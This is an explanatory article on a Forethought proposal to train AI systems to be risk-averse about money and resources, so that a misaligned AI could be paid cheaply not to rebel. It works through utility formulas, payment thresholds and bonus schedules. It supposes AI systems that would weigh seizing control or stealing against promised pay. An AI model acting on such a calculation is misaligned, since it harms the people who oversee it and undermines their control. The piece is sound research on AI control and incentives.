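Forethought proposes training AI systems to be risk-averse about money, computing power and other resources, to make it affordable to pay an AI with harmful goals not to rebel. A risk-neutral AI with a 50% chance of seizing control of everything would cooperate only if offered more than half of everything.

The proposed AI would value wealth of $w$ dollars at approximately

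$$u(w) = 1 - e^{-0.01w} .$$

This value can never exceed 1, however rich the AI becomes. The AI would take a certain $40 over an even chance of $100, because it values that chance at about $38. A rebellion with a 50% chance of success is worth at most 0.5 to it. If it believes there is a 51% chance that people will keep their promise to pay, an offer of about $394 is worth slightly more to it than the rebellion. At 10% annual interest, $394 is equivalent to about 10 cents a day.

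Unlike most people, an AI with this type of risk aversion also makes the same choices whether it has $1 or $1 million, so it doesn't become bolder as it saves its wages. But if it were even more risk-averse, it might steal $10 when it was almost sure to succeed, rather than wait for a larger payment that might not arrive.

Forethought suggests letting models choose between real gambles during training, such as $4 for certain or an even chance of $10, and spend their winnings under supervision. It advises developers to actually pay, because capable models could probably tell if an offer was fake and the payments are cheap. Nobody can safely test a model on a genuine chance to take over the world, but Forethought reports that in early experiments with language models, risk aversion learned at low stakes carried over substantially, though imperfectly, to extremely high stakes.

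### What a risk-averse agent would do with shares

Training an AI in this way would reintroduce the trait that made managers play it safe. The next table applies the formula above to the two projects for different share sizes.

| Agent's pay from the safe project | Agent's pay from the risky project | Value of the risky project to the agent | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $5 or $16 | $10.35 | Risky |
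| $33 | $16.50 or $52.80 | about $33 | Nearly indifferent |
| $100 | $50 or $160 | $90.58 | Safe |
| $1,000 | $500 or $1,600 | $569 | Safe |

This agent makes the manager's cautious choice whenever its share of the safe project is worth more than about $33. But the manager with no other wealth took the safe project however small her share was, and $200 in savings was enough to change her mind. Savings wouldn't change the AI's choice, so the firm would have to reduce its share instead. Giving it shares just as large in many independent projects wouldn't help, because it would refuse each gamble as it would a single one. More projects make it bolder only if the firm divides the same total stake among them, so that each stake is smaller.

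Small shares provide a very weak incentive. With a share of the best possible size, worth about $17 in the safe project, the agent values the risky project only 41 cents more than the safe one, so an offer of 50 cents to recommend the safe project could change its advice.

Milder risk aversion would avoid most of this. Forethought also considers an AI that is 10,000 times less risk-averse and almost neutral about gambles of around $1,000. It would take the risky project as long as its share of the safe project was worth less than about $330,000. The payment needed to prevent a rebellion would rise in the same proportion, to $3.94 million, or about $1,000 a day. Forethought thinks paying a very capable agent this much could still be affordable.

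The other remedy is to change how pay rises with the result. Forethought argues that a firm can get a risk-averse AI to treat the firm's money neutrally, just as hedge funds design salaries and bonuses so that cautious traders take worthwhile risks. For the more risk-averse AI, this means setting payments so that their value to the agent, rather than their dollar amount, rises in a straight line with the result. One such schedule pays about $29 for a result of 50, $69 for 100 and $161 for 160. The risky project is then worth about $74 to the agent and the safe one $69, so the agent's preference for the risky project is 12 times as strong as with the best ordinary share.

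These payments are convex, like an option. Raising the result from 100 to 160 adds $92 to the payment, while lowering it from 100 to 50 removes only $41. Because no amount of money is worth more than 1 to this agent, the payment would have to become infinite at a result of 200. The firm would need to cap it or start with smaller payments.

The firm also has to know how risk-averse the agent really is. Executives' options raised risk partly by encouraging firms to borrow more, which didn't require better projects. Convex pay could similarly lead an AI to take more risk without choosing better projects if its training hadn't worked as intended. A risk-neutral agent on the same schedule would prefer an even chance of 0 or 160 to the safe project. That gamble averages only 80 for the firm, but it would pay the agent about $80 on average, compared with $69 for the safe project.
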